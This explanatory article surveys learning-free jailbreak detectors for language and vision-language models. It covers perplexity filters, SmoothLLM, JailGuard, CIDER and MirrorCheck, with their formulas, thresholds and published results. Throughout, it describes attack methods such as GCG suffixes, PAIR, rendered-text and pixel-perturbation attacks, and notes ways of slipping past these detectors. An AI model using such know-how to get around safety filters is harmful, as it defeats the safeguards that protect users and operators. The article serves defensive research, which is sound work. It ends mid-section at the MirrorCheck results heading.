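# Learning-free jailbreak detection: how hand-crafted rules work and why they do not generalize

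## What a jailbreak detector does and what makes one learning-free

A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a safety-trained AI model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak detector is a program that runs alongside the model and flags inputs that look like jailbreaks, so that the operator can block them. Some detectors learn to recognize attacks from collected examples. Others, called learning-free, apply a rule that a person worked out in advance, such as "small changes to an attack make the model's answers unstable". Because such a rule doesn't depend on examples of old attacks, it might also catch the new ones that attackers keep inventing. Published results are mixed, especially for models that accept images as well as text.

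### Safety training and its gaps

A large language model learns to continue text by training on a vast amount of writing, some of it harmful, so its developers add safety training afterwards. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) name the two usual stages in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates curated examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developers adjust it towards answers that people judge safe. After both stages, a model will usually refuse to explain how to break into a government database.

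That refusal is learned, and it has gaps. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) traces them to incomplete training data, the ambiguity of language and the uncertainty in how models generate text. Liu and colleagues describe jailbreaking as an optimization problem in which the attacker chooses an input x to maximize H(M(x)), subject to T(x) < ε. Here M(x) is the model's output, H measures how harmful that output is, T measures how toxic the input looks on its face, and ε is the level at which a filter would react. The constraint makes detection hard because, by this definition, a good jailbreak shows few signs of toxicity in its input.

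A plainly worded harmful request is therefore not a jailbreak. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of input: safe questions, which the model answers; plain harmful questions, which it mostly refuses; and harmful questions that an attack method has transformed, which it may answer. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, however, use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and one of their two test sets consists of short safe and unsafe questions that no attack method has transformed. A detector can do well on such a set by recognizing harmful topics, because none of the requests are disguised.

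### Why images widen the room for attack

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical design. An image encoder turns the image into vectors of numbers, a projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the image and text together and writes the answer.

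Text reaches the model as units from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can only exchange one unit for another. Images allow much finer changes, because a color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values and an attacker can shift each by an amount too small to see. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that got vision-language models to answer 96% of the questions in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

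Joining the two parts may also weaken the model's safety training. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning a language model to handle images led it to disregard its previous safety training. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effect inside the model. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The paper measured how closely the last token's hidden state at each layer resembled refusal words such as "sorry". The resemblance was weaker for jailbreaks than for direct harmful questions, and it peaked in later layers, later still when the jailbreak included a generated image. Attacks with late peaks also succeeded more often, though this is a correlation. The paper's proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that the model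 must turn the picture into something like text before it can recognize the request.

Liang and colleagues found a seemingly conflicting result. Simple classifiers on the hidden states separated safe from harmful image-and-text inputs with over 90% accuracy from the fourth layer on, compared with roughly the tenth in text-only models. But their harmful inputs were plain requests with matching pictures. If both findings hold, images delay the recognition of disguised harm but not of harm in general.

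### What the attacks change

Liang and colleagues sort attacks on vision-language models into two groups. Perturbation attacks change an image's pixel values by numerical optimization, typically using gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would alter the model's output. Prompt-manipulation attacks rewrite, render or rearrange the text or image, usually without gradients.

Prompt manipulation covers several different kinds of attack. In a rendered-text attack, the request appears as text or a diagram inside the image, while the typed prompt looks innocent. Other attacks split the harm between image and text. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a weapon with the question "How to assemble this?", which is harmless on its own. Some attacks transform the input in an unusual way so that it no longer resembles anything in the safety training. Attackers can also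 apply text-only methods to these models, such as role-play scripts or conversations that escalate over many turns.

Six attacks recur in the experiments on detection:

| Attack | Group | What it changes in the input |
|---|---|---|
| VAJM | perturbation | the pixels of an image, which then works with many harmful questions |
| UMK | perturbation | the pixels, and also a stretch of text before the question |
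| FC-Attack | prompt manipulation | the form of the request, which becomes a flowchart |
| MML | prompt manipulation | the legibility of the request, which the model can recover only by combining image and text |
| JOOD | prompt manipulation | the whole input, which takes on a form unlike the training data |
| HADES | prompt manipulation | the image, through both its construction and added perturbation |

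The grouping is imperfect, since UMK alters text and HADES alters pixels, but it is still useful because different attacks leave different traces. Xu and colleagues observe that software for reading text in images can catch rendered requests but fails against perturbations. They built their own detector, CIDER, specifically for perturbation attacks. It checks whether an image loses its connection to the text after a program removes noise from the image.

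### Score, threshold and decision

Almost all jailbreak detectors compute a score s(x) for the input x and flag the input if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Depending on the detector, the score can be based on the input alone, the model's answers to altered copies of the input, or the model's hidden states and gradients.

Researchers usually set the threshold using benign inputs. Xu and colleagues set it so that 95% of clean images pass. Liang and colleagues use the 90th percentile of the scores on about 100 harmless questions with pictures, so they accept false alarms on about one in ten such inputs.

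A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Suppose four attacks score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.45, and five benign inputs score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags three of the four attacks, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five benign inputs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false positive, but the detector then flags only one of the four attacks.

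Because these rates change with the threshold, researchers prefer AUROC, which does not. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots one rate against the other as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the attack scores higher in 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

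A value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, with benign inputs tending to score higher than attacks. If the four attacks and the five benign inputs swapped scores, the AUROC would be 0.20. The score would be just as informative as before, but in the wrong direction. An operator who knew this could flag low scores instead, but would then miss the attacks that the original rule ranked correctly, and operators do not know which attack comes next. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.44, a mild reversal, for JailGuard on the model Qwen2.5-VL. JailGuard looks for unstable answers, but some attacks drew the same response from the model every time, while rotating a harmless photograph could change the answer.

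AUROC also doesn't show operators how many false alarms to expect. Most real traffic is benign, so even a small false positive rate produces many of them. Among 10,000 inputs with 10 attacks, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% raises 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. For this reason, Liang and colleagues also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, which is a much stricter test. The attack success rate instead measures the share of attack inputs that still get a harmful answer. An attack that the detector misses can still fail because the model refuses.

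### Two senses of "learning-free"

Liang and colleagues divide existing detectors into learning-based ones, which are trained on attack-specific data (inputs produced by a jailbreak method), and learning-free ones, which use hand-crafted heuristics. A hand-crafted heuristic, or rule, is the designers' assumption about how attacks differ from ordinary inputs, turned into a score and a threshold. They say learning-based detectors do well on the attacks they were trained on and poorly on others, while learning-free detectors don't depend on attack-specific data but are less accurate.

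Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, the October 2025 version of the same work, that accuracy is lost because complex situations need a long list of rules, and nobody can write the whole list in advance. The study they cite for this compares rule-based and data-driven approaches in industrial monitoring, so for jailbreaks the argument is an analogy that needs its own evidence. It does identify the weak point of a learning-free detector, which has one fewer tie to known attacks because it uses no training data, but whose rule still depends on an assumption about what attacks look like.

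GradSafe appears on both sides of the division because it has two variants. Both compare the gradients that a prompt produces in the model with those of known unsafe prompts. GradSafe-Zero averages the similarities and applies a fixed threshold, which was 0.25 in the tests by Xie and colleagues. GradSafe-Adapt feeds the similarities into a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained on labeled prompts. The October version names the variant on each side, whereas the other version cites GradSafe in both lists. The term "attack data" fits GradSafe-Adapt only loosely, since Xie and colleagues trained it on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts labeled for toxicity, only some of which are jailbreaks.

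"Learning-free" in the usual sense, then, means that nobody fitted parameters to examples of attacks. A stricter sense would be that the designers used no attacks at all, not even to choose a threshold, a layer or a setting. Detectors of the second sort are rare:

- For GradSafe-Zero, Xie and colleagues used two unsafe and two safe prompts to decide which of some 2.5 million slices of the model's parameters to compare.
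- For HiddenDetect, which scores how strongly the hidden states resemble a refusal, Jiang and colleagues chose the layers with six unsafe and six safe prompts. The unsafe ones include requests written into pictures and a role-play script, so actual jailbreak formats helped to set up the detector.
- For CIDER, Xu and colleagues computed candidate thresholds from clean images, but settled on the 95% pass rate after plotting how many attacked images each candidate would catch.

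A few examples influence a detector less than thousands of training examples would, but they can still bias it towards attacks like the ones its designers had. The detector will then score better in later tests on similar attacks than on unfamiliar ones.

Papers also apply these labels differently. Jiang and colleagues mark GradSafe and HiddenDetect as "training-free" but not CIDER, JailGuard or MirrorCheck (a detector that checks the image against a caption of it). Liang and colleagues treat the last three as learning-free. Jiang and colleagues may have left CIDER unmarked because it depends on a trained denoising network. A detector can also learn without attack-specific data. Liang and colleagues, for example, fit the parameters of their proposed detector only to safe questions and plain harmful questions.

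### Complex multimodal scenarios

The claim that rules fail "in complex scenarios" is ambiguous, because a test can be complex in more than one way. It can include several attack families, so that no single trace identifies all of them. It can include inputs whose meaning depends on text and image together, so that checking either one alone finds nothing. It can also include varied benign traffic.

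A detector calibrated on one kind of harmless input may wrongly flag another kind, a problem called benign shift. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* demonstrates this on JailDAM, a one-class detector, which models only benign inputs and flags whatever lies far from them. In the original test, 95% of the inputs JailDAM flagged were attacks. When the experimenters added unfamiliar harmless material, such as questions about medical images, that figure fell to 57% and the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71, although JailDAM still caught about 95% of the attacks. JailDAM is a learned detector, but a hand-made rule with a fixed threshold is vulnerable to the same problem, and a test with a single benign dataset would not reveal it.

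Four kinds of evidence help assess how well hand-made rules work, and they deserve different weight. Developers' own tests can show that a rule works on attacks the developers picked. When other researchers compare several detectors on the same attacks, the developers no longer pick the attacks, but the researchers are usually proposing a rival detector. Mathematical results put limits on what a fixed score can do, under assumptions that real inputs may not meet. Experiments that replace the hand-made rule with a learned one, and change nothing else in the detector, come closest to testing whether the rule itself is at fault.

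## Developers' tests of rules based on odd wording or unstable answers

Developers wrote several early learning-free rules to counter GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack on text-only models that Zou and colleagues released in 2023. GCG appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps replacing them, guided by the model's gradients, until the model complies. Suffixes optimized on open models also worked on commercial chatbots, but they looked like gibberish and usually stopped working when someone changed a few characters. Developers based a detection rule on each weakness, and JailGuard later extended the fragility rule to images.

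### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text W of n tokens, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula

PPL(W) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where Pr is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1/1,000, it is 1,000. GCG's suffixes score high because the program picks each token for its effect on the model's answer, and nothing in its objective rewards readable text.

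In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) built a perplexity filter with a fixed threshold, set at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench. They needed no jailbreaks to choose it. Those requests therefore all pass the filter, but a safety-trained model refuses most of them anyway.

A long prompt can hide a gibberish suffix because perplexity averages over all tokens. Suppose 60 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. The whole prompt scores only about 95. Jain and colleagues therefore tested a second version that scores the prompt in windows of 10 tokens and flags it if any window exceeds the threshold.

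Jain and colleagues tested both versions against GCG attacks on five models of about seven billion parameters each. The windowed filter caught practically every attack, and the plain one let through 1% on a single model. Both also flagged some harmless requests. On ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, the plain filter passed an average of 93.7% and the windowed one 91.1%, with a low of 83.9% on one model. Jain and colleagues called dropping one in ten harmless requests "untenable" and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses instead of rejecting them.

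They also simulated an attacker who knows about the filter by adding perplexity to the quantity that GCG minimizes. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, nearly all attacks passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With larger weights, the attack stopped working. Shorter suffixes did better, with those of 10 tokens succeeding 52% of the time and passing the windowed filter 32% of the time. The filter worked because the optimizers of 2023 couldn't find text that was both readable and effective. Later optimizers could, and *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG.

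In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) also used perplexity but trained a classifier on it. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model, for 1,407 prompts made with GCG, 79 jailbreaks written by people and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

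Length helps separate GCG attacks from harmless prompts with extreme scores. GCG adds a long suffix to a complete request, whereas many of those harmless prompts were very short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length together and compared it with fixed thresholds using the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the first. The classifier scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a threshold of 1,000 and 83.3% for a threshold of 400. The classifier isn't learning-free, because it learned from attack examples.

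The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, although its training data included similar ones. These jailbreaks are fluent English, so their perplexity is as low as that of ordinary prompts. A better boundary can reduce false alarms, but it can't make perplexity distinguish these jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found the same split in a test on Google's Gemini models, using instructions hidden in material the model reads. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that generates unreadable tokens and poorly against one that writes readable text. Attackers can also measure perplexity themselves and discard any prompt that scores too high.

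### SmoothLLM's vote over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) built *SmoothLLM*, a defense that relies on GCG's suffixes often failing when some of their characters change. In their tests, changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A separate judge decides whether each answer is harmful. If most are harmless, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmless answers.

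The vote amplifies whatever a single copy tends to do. Let α be the probability that an altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With N independent copies, the defense succeeds when at least half of them fail, which has the probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For a fragile attack with an α of 0.8, ten copies raise the chance of success from 80% to 99%. For a sturdier attack with an α of 0.3, they lower it from 30% to 15%.

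Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM worked better against GCG than against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in fluent prose. Without a defense, GCG succeeded in 98% of attempts on the model Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, and SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. The alterations also made the models less useful. Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when SmoothLLM used 20 copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters.

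### How JailGuard works

In *JailGuard* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues extended the premise to all attacks on text and images. They argue that attackers rely on elaborate templates or finely tuned perturbations, so a small alteration is likely to break the attack and change the model's answer. A harmless question should get much the same answer when altered in the same way. JailGuard also targets hijacking attacks, in which planted instructions make the model do a different task from the one the user wanted.

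Unlike SmoothLLM, JailGuard compares the answers with one another, so for most inputs it doesn't need to judge whether an answer is harmful. It creates the altered copies with programs called mutators, of which Zhang and colleagues wrote 18:

| Input | What changes | Mutators |
|---|---|---|
| Text | characters | random replacement, insertion and deletion; punctuation insertion |
| Text | words | synonym replacement |
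| Text | the whole prompt | translation into a random language and back |
| Text | characters, mostly in key sentences | targeted replacement and insertion |
| Image | geometry | horizontal flip, vertical flip, rotation, crop and resize |
| Image | one region | a small black mask |
| Image | pixel values | solarization, grayscale, blur, color jitter, posterization |

The targeted mutators are designed for long role-play scripts, which tend to repeat names and instructions. They count how often each word occurs, add up the counts in each sentence, and alter characters in the three sentences with the highest totals at five times the usual rate.

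JailGuard normally combines several mutators. For each copy of a text prompt, it picks targeted insertion with a probability of 52%, and punctuation insertion or translation with a probability of 24% each. For images, it picks blur (45%), rotation (34%) or posterization (21%), which reduces the number of color levels. The decision then takes five steps:

1. JailGuard makes N altered copies of the input, eight by default, and gets the model's answer to each.
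2. It converts each answer into a vector by averaging standard word vectors, and computes the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ between every two answers. Identical answers have a similarity of 1.
3. It divides each row of the similarity table by its sum. Row i becomes a set of shares Qᵢ(k) that add up to 1 and describe how answer i relates to all the answers.
4. It compares every two rows using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another: Dᵢⱼ = Σ Qᵢ(k) · log(Qᵢ(k)/Qⱼ(k)), summed over k.
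5. It flags the input if any Dᵢⱼ reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

As an example with invented numbers, take three copies of a text jailbreak. The model complies with copies A and B, in similar words, but refuses copy C:

| Answer | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Row after division by its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.417, 0.375, 0.208 |
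| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375, 0.417, 0.208 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.500 |

Rows A and B are nearly the same, with a divergence of only 0.004. The divergence of A from C is 0.417 · log(0.417/0.250) + 0.375 · log(0.375/0.250) + 0.208 · log(0.208/0.500), or about 0.18. The divergence of C from A is about 0.21. Both values are far above 0.02, so JailGuard flags the prompt.

If all three answers had a similarity of 0.9 to one another, the largest divergence would be about 0.004 and JailGuard would let the prompt through. If the answers were all harmless but more varied, with similarities of 0.7, the divergence would be about 0.045 and JailGuard would raise a false alarm, because its score measures only disagreement, whatever the cause.

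A single deviating answer is enough to trigger JailGuard's divergence test, but it would be outvoted under SmoothLLM. When Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's altered copies but replaced the divergence test with SmoothLLM's vote and a search for refusal phrases, the share of text attacks caught fell from 86% to 42%.

If the model refuses every copy, the answers diverge little, so JailGuard has an extra rule that flags any input for which every answer contains a refusal phrase. It has no such rule for attacks that work on every copy and produce similar answers.

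### What its designers tuned on attacks

Zhang and colleagues developed JailGuard on a random 70% of their dataset, attacks included. An optimization program searched this development set for the best combination of mutators and their probabilities, and the designers chose both thresholds from results on the same data. Liang and colleagues class JailGuard as learning-free, but the label fits only loosely, because the designers devised the premise about fragility by hand but fitted the settings to examples of attacks.

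Zhang and colleagues then reported their main results on the whole dataset, so they had already used most of the test items to set up the detector. This probably inflated the scores only a little. JailGuard has few settings, and most text mutators stayed at around 80% accuracy for any threshold between 0.01 and 0.1. With mutators picked at random from the full list, accuracy on text was 82.3%, compared with 86.1% for the optimized combination.

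The bigger limitation is that the development set was drawn at random from the same 15 attack types that appear in the test, so the results at best describe new examples of familiar attacks. Zhang and colleagues warn that "the detection performance may not be maintained on unseen attacks". They also say the settings are specific to each model and advise users to retune them before deployment.

### Results of JailGuard's own test

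The dataset has 11,000 items. The text part contains 4,000 attacks of 12 types and 6,000 harmless instructions, and the image part contains 400 attacks of three types and 600 harmless inputs. The designers kept only attacks that had succeeded against the model under test, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 for text and MiniGPT-4 for images. Half of the text attacks are hijacking attacks, so the overall text score only partly measures jailbreak detection.

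JailGuard correctly classified 86.14% of the text items and 82.90% of the image items. A detector that flagged nothing would score 60% on each set, because 60% of the items are harmless. JailGuard detected 86% of the text attacks and 88% of the image attacks, but it also flagged 14% of the harmless text prompts. The published figures imply that it flagged 124 of the 600 harmless image inputs, or 21%.

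Among the methods compared with JailGuard on text, a version of SmoothLLM had the highest accuracy, at 74.33%. It detected 45% of the attacks, partly because it looks for refusal phrases, which a model is unlikely to produce when an attacker hijacks it for a task that looks harmless. The comparison also favors JailGuard because its designers tuned it on this dataset but ran SmoothLLM with alteration settings based on SmoothLLM's original paper.

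Zhang and colleagues also tested the windowed perplexity filter, with a threshold chosen by Jain and colleagues' method. It caught 99% of the attacks but let only 5.8% of the harmless prompts pass, too few for the filter to be usable, compared with 91% in the original test. The two tests took their harmless prompts from different collections and may have used different models to compute perplexity, which could explain the gap.

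Zhang and colleagues report results of 76.56% to 100% for individual attacks, but these figures use whichever of JailGuard's mutators or combinations did best on each attack. An operator wouldn't know in advance which to use. The default combination caught more than 70% of attacks for 10 of the 12 types of text attack. One of the 12, DeepInception, contributed only two examples, because the other 298 attempts had failed to jailbreak the model.

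The mutators differed in which attacks they exposed. Inserting punctuation did little against long role-play scripts, because the scripts still made sense afterwards. Translating the prompt into another language and back caught 90% of the template-based jailbreaks, and replacing words with synonyms caught 97% of the attacks made with TAP, in which a language model refines the request step by step. But these heavier changes also altered the answers to harmless questions. Translation left 79% of the harmless prompts unflagged and synonym replacement left 72%, compared with 86% for the default combination. Each attack breaks only under particular changes, so a developer who assumes that attacks are fragile still doesn't know which change will break the next one.

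The number of copies involves a similar trade-off. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 2 to 32 on a subset of 1,000 text items and 200 image items. The share of attacks caught rose from 66% to 100% on text and from 60% to 100% on images. Accuracy mostly peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then declined, because a harmless prompt is more likely to produce a differing answer when the model answers more times. They describe the loss from cutting eight copies to four as slight, and recommend four to six when computing power is limited. Even then, each input requires several extra answers from the model, which *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* calls impractical for high-volume use.

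There is much less evidence on images than on text. The image tests cover one perturbation attack and two forms of rendered text, with 400 examples in total and one target model. They do not include flowcharts or the unfamiliar transformations that JOOD uses.

Zhang and colleagues also tested JailGuard against attackers who know how it works. They padded 200 text attacks with harmless sentences full of frequent words, to draw the targeted mutators away from the attack. The share of attacks detected fell from 90% to 84% with targeted replacement and from 84% to 82.5% with targeted insertion. The padding interferes only with the step that selects key sentences. The experiment didn't test a more direct attack, which would search for jailbreaks that keep working after the prompt is altered.

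## Developers' tests of rules that check the image against the text or the answer

JailGuard's score depends on how the model answers, so it works less well when the model's safety training is weak. CIDER instead compares the image with the user's text, and MirrorCheck compares the image with a new picture generated from the model's description of it. Their developers tested both only on attacks that alter pixels.

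### CIDER's premise

A perturbation attack searches for an image x that makes the model likely to give a chosen answer a to a harmful query q. The attacker maximizes log F(a | q, x), where F is the probability the model assigns to the answer. Xu and colleagues argue that this search leaves some of the query's harmful meaning in the image. A person still sees an ordinary photograph, but an image encoder places it closer to the query than it places a clean one.

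They measured closeness with the image and text encoders of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. Each encoder produces a vector called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The developers paired each of 40 harmful queries from HarmBench, a standard collection, with five attacked images and five ordinary photographs, which made 200 pairs of each kind. For a given query, the attacked images were almost always closer to the query than the ordinary photographs were. But similarity also varied widely from query to query, so no single cutoff separated the two groups well.

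The change in an image's similarity to the query during denoising separated attacked images from clean ones better. Attacked images became less similar to the query, while clean images changed less. The attacked images still jailbroke the model on many queries after denoising, so denoising alone is not a defense.

This experiment supports a weaker claim than the premise. The five attacked images came from VAJM, and each was used with all 40 queries, so no image can contain the specific meaning of every query. The images may resemble harmful text in a general way, which would be enough for CIDER to work.

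### How CIDER decides

CIDER runs before the vision-language model and never consults it:

1. It computes the embeddings of the text and the image, and their cosine similarity.
2. It runs a diffusion denoiser, a neural network that removes noise in small steps, for up to 350 steps, and saves a version of the image every 50 steps.
3. It computes the similarity between the text and each saved version.
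4. It flags the input if any saved version is less similar to the text than the original image was, by more than the threshold τ.

The condition in step 4 is

cos(T, I₀) − cos(T, Iₖ) > τ for at least one k among 50, 100, …, 350

where T is the embedding of the text, I₀ that of the original image, and Iₖ that of the image after k denoising steps. If CIDER flags the input, the user gets a fixed refusal. Otherwise the model receives the original image, not a cleaned one.

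The following similarities are invented, with a threshold of 0.03:

| Denoising steps | Attacked image, harmful query | Clean photograph, harmful query | Clean photograph, question about the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 150 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 250 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
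| 350 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The attacked image has lost 0.04 after 150 steps, so CIDER flags it. The clean photograph with the harmful query never loses more than 0.01, so it passes. CIDER doesn't check the query itself and relies on the model to refuse it.

The last column shows how a false alarm could arise. The question is about something in the photograph, so the question and the photograph start out similar. Denoising also removes some real detail from the photograph, which lowers the similarity by 0.04 after 300 steps, so CIDER blocks a harmless question.

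Xu and colleagues calibrated the threshold and its 95% pass rate on pairs like those in the middle column, where the harmful queries were unrelated to the photographs. In such pairs, there is little connection for denoising to weaken. People who upload a picture usually ask about it, so a false alarm rate measured on unrelated pairs may be lower than the rate they would see.

### CIDER's results on perturbation attacks

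In the main test, CIDER detected 79.69% of the attacked pairs. Xu and colleagues describe 800 pairs built from 160 HarmBench queries, although the published percentages fit 640 pairs better. Either way, the queries share only four or five attacked images, so the denoiser was tested on very few different images despite the large number of queries.

They then tested CIDER on 200 queries from another collection, RedTeam-2k, and afterwards against another attack, ImgJP, which also optimizes pixels. The table gives attack success rates without and with CIDER.

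| | VAJM images, HarmBench queries | RedTeam-2k queries | ImgJP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacked pairs detected | 79.69% | 81.37% | 93.87% |
| Attack success on LLaVA-1.5 | 60% → 0% | 30% → 2% | 61% → 3.5% |
| Attack success on MiniGPT-4 | 57% → 9% | 44% → 16% | 52.5% → 4% |
| Attack success on InstructBLIP | low → 2% | 24% → 4% | 4% → 1.5% |
| Attack success on Qwen-VL | low → 1% | 11% → 2% | 6.5% → 0% |

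The fall to zero on LLaVA is larger than the detection rate implies. CIDER missed about 20% of the pairs. If those misses were spread evenly over successful and failed attacks, about 12% of the pairs would still have jailbroken LLaVA. On MiniGPT-4 with the RedTeam-2k queries, the same calculation gives about 8%, but the actual rate was 16%. The attacks that CIDER missed were mostly harmless to LLaVA but not to MiniGPT-4. One possible reason is that CIDER uses LLaVA's own encoders, so an image that strongly affects LLaVA also shifts CIDER's score. CIDER can run in front of any model, but it may work best for the model whose encoders it uses.

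For comparison, Xu and colleagues ran JailGuard on the same type of attack. It detected 94% of the attacked pairs when GPT-4V answered, 69.5% with MiniGPT-4, 39.5% with LLaVA and 32.25% with InstructBLIP. They attribute the differences to the models' safety training, because JailGuard needs the model to refuse some of the altered copies. JailGuard did better on MiniGPT-4 in its developers' own test, where most of the image attack types were rendered text.

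CIDER is also much faster than JailGuard. It added about one second per input to the 6 to 8 seconds that most of the models took to answer, while JailGuard multiplied the total time by eight or nine.

CIDER doesn't depend heavily on its trained denoiser. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with non-local means, a classical filter that involves no learning, attack success rose from 0% to 8% on LLaVA but hardly changed on the other three open models. The filter reduced the quality of answers to ordinary questions slightly more than the denoiser did. CIDER could therefore work without the denoising network, but it would still need encoders trained for other purposes.

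CIDER's reported success is limited to optimized images. Xu and colleagues call its effectiveness against other jailbreaks "uncertain" and tested none of them, including requests rendered as text. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the check and optimizes the image to keep its similarity stable under denoising.

### What CIDER costs on ordinary questions

MM-Vet is a benchmark of harmless questions about images, on which GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1. The models' scores fell by about 30% when CIDER was added. If a refusal earns no marks, CIDER must have blocked questions that would have earned about 30% of the models' marks, far more than the 5% of clean images that the threshold was supposed to reject.

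Xu and colleagues blame the policy of refusing whenever CIDER flags an image. They tried a gentler version that gives the model the denoised image instead. This version caused almost no loss on MM-Vet but lost much of the protection, as expected, since denoised images could still jailbreak the model. As a future improvement, they suggest using several thresholds for different types of content.

The refusal policy makes each false alarm damaging, but the number of false alarms more likely comes from calibrating the threshold on unrelated image-text pairs, since MM-Vet questions are about the pictures they come with. The losses were concentrated in recognition, knowledge and language generation, and CIDER had little effect on reading text, spatial awareness or mathematics. This loosely fits that explanation, because a question about recognizing an object shares its subject with the photograph,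 but nobody has tested it directly. Calibrating the threshold on harmless questions about images would test it, and would probably lower the share of attacks caught.

### How MirrorCheck works

MirrorCheck was originally designed to detect images that mislead a model about what they show. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's goal as an incorrect caption or classification, and none of its attacks is meant to obtain a harmful answer. The attacker chooses the false caption in advance in a targeted attack, but accepts any wrong description in an untargeted one.

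MirrorCheck first has the model describe the image. A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, then draws a new picture from that description. An image encoder converts both pictures into embeddings, and MirrorCheck flags the input if their cosine similarity is below a threshold.

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog so that the model describes it as a red bus. An image generator working from that description draws a bus, which doesn't match the photograph. For a clean photograph, it should draw a different dog with a similar embedding. In one test on UniDiffuser, a model that writes captions, the average similarity was 0.72 for clean images and 0.41 for attacked ones. The ranges overlapped, since one clean image scored 0.24 and one attacked image scored 0.87.

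Fares and colleagues had MirrorCheck draw a picture, rather than compare the image directly with the description, because models that compare images with text often ignore word order and the positions of objects. Their results support this choice. A direct comparison using CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders, classified only 51% to 62% of inputs correctly, on test sets where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

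Fares and colleagues say they chose MirrorCheck's threshold to maximize the gap between the true and false positive rates, which requires examples of attacks as well as clean images. They also recommend recalibrating it for each generator and encoder. MirrorCheck trains no model, so it counts as learning-free in the usual sense, but its published accuracy depends on the operator having attacked images to calibrate on.

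### MirrorCheck's results

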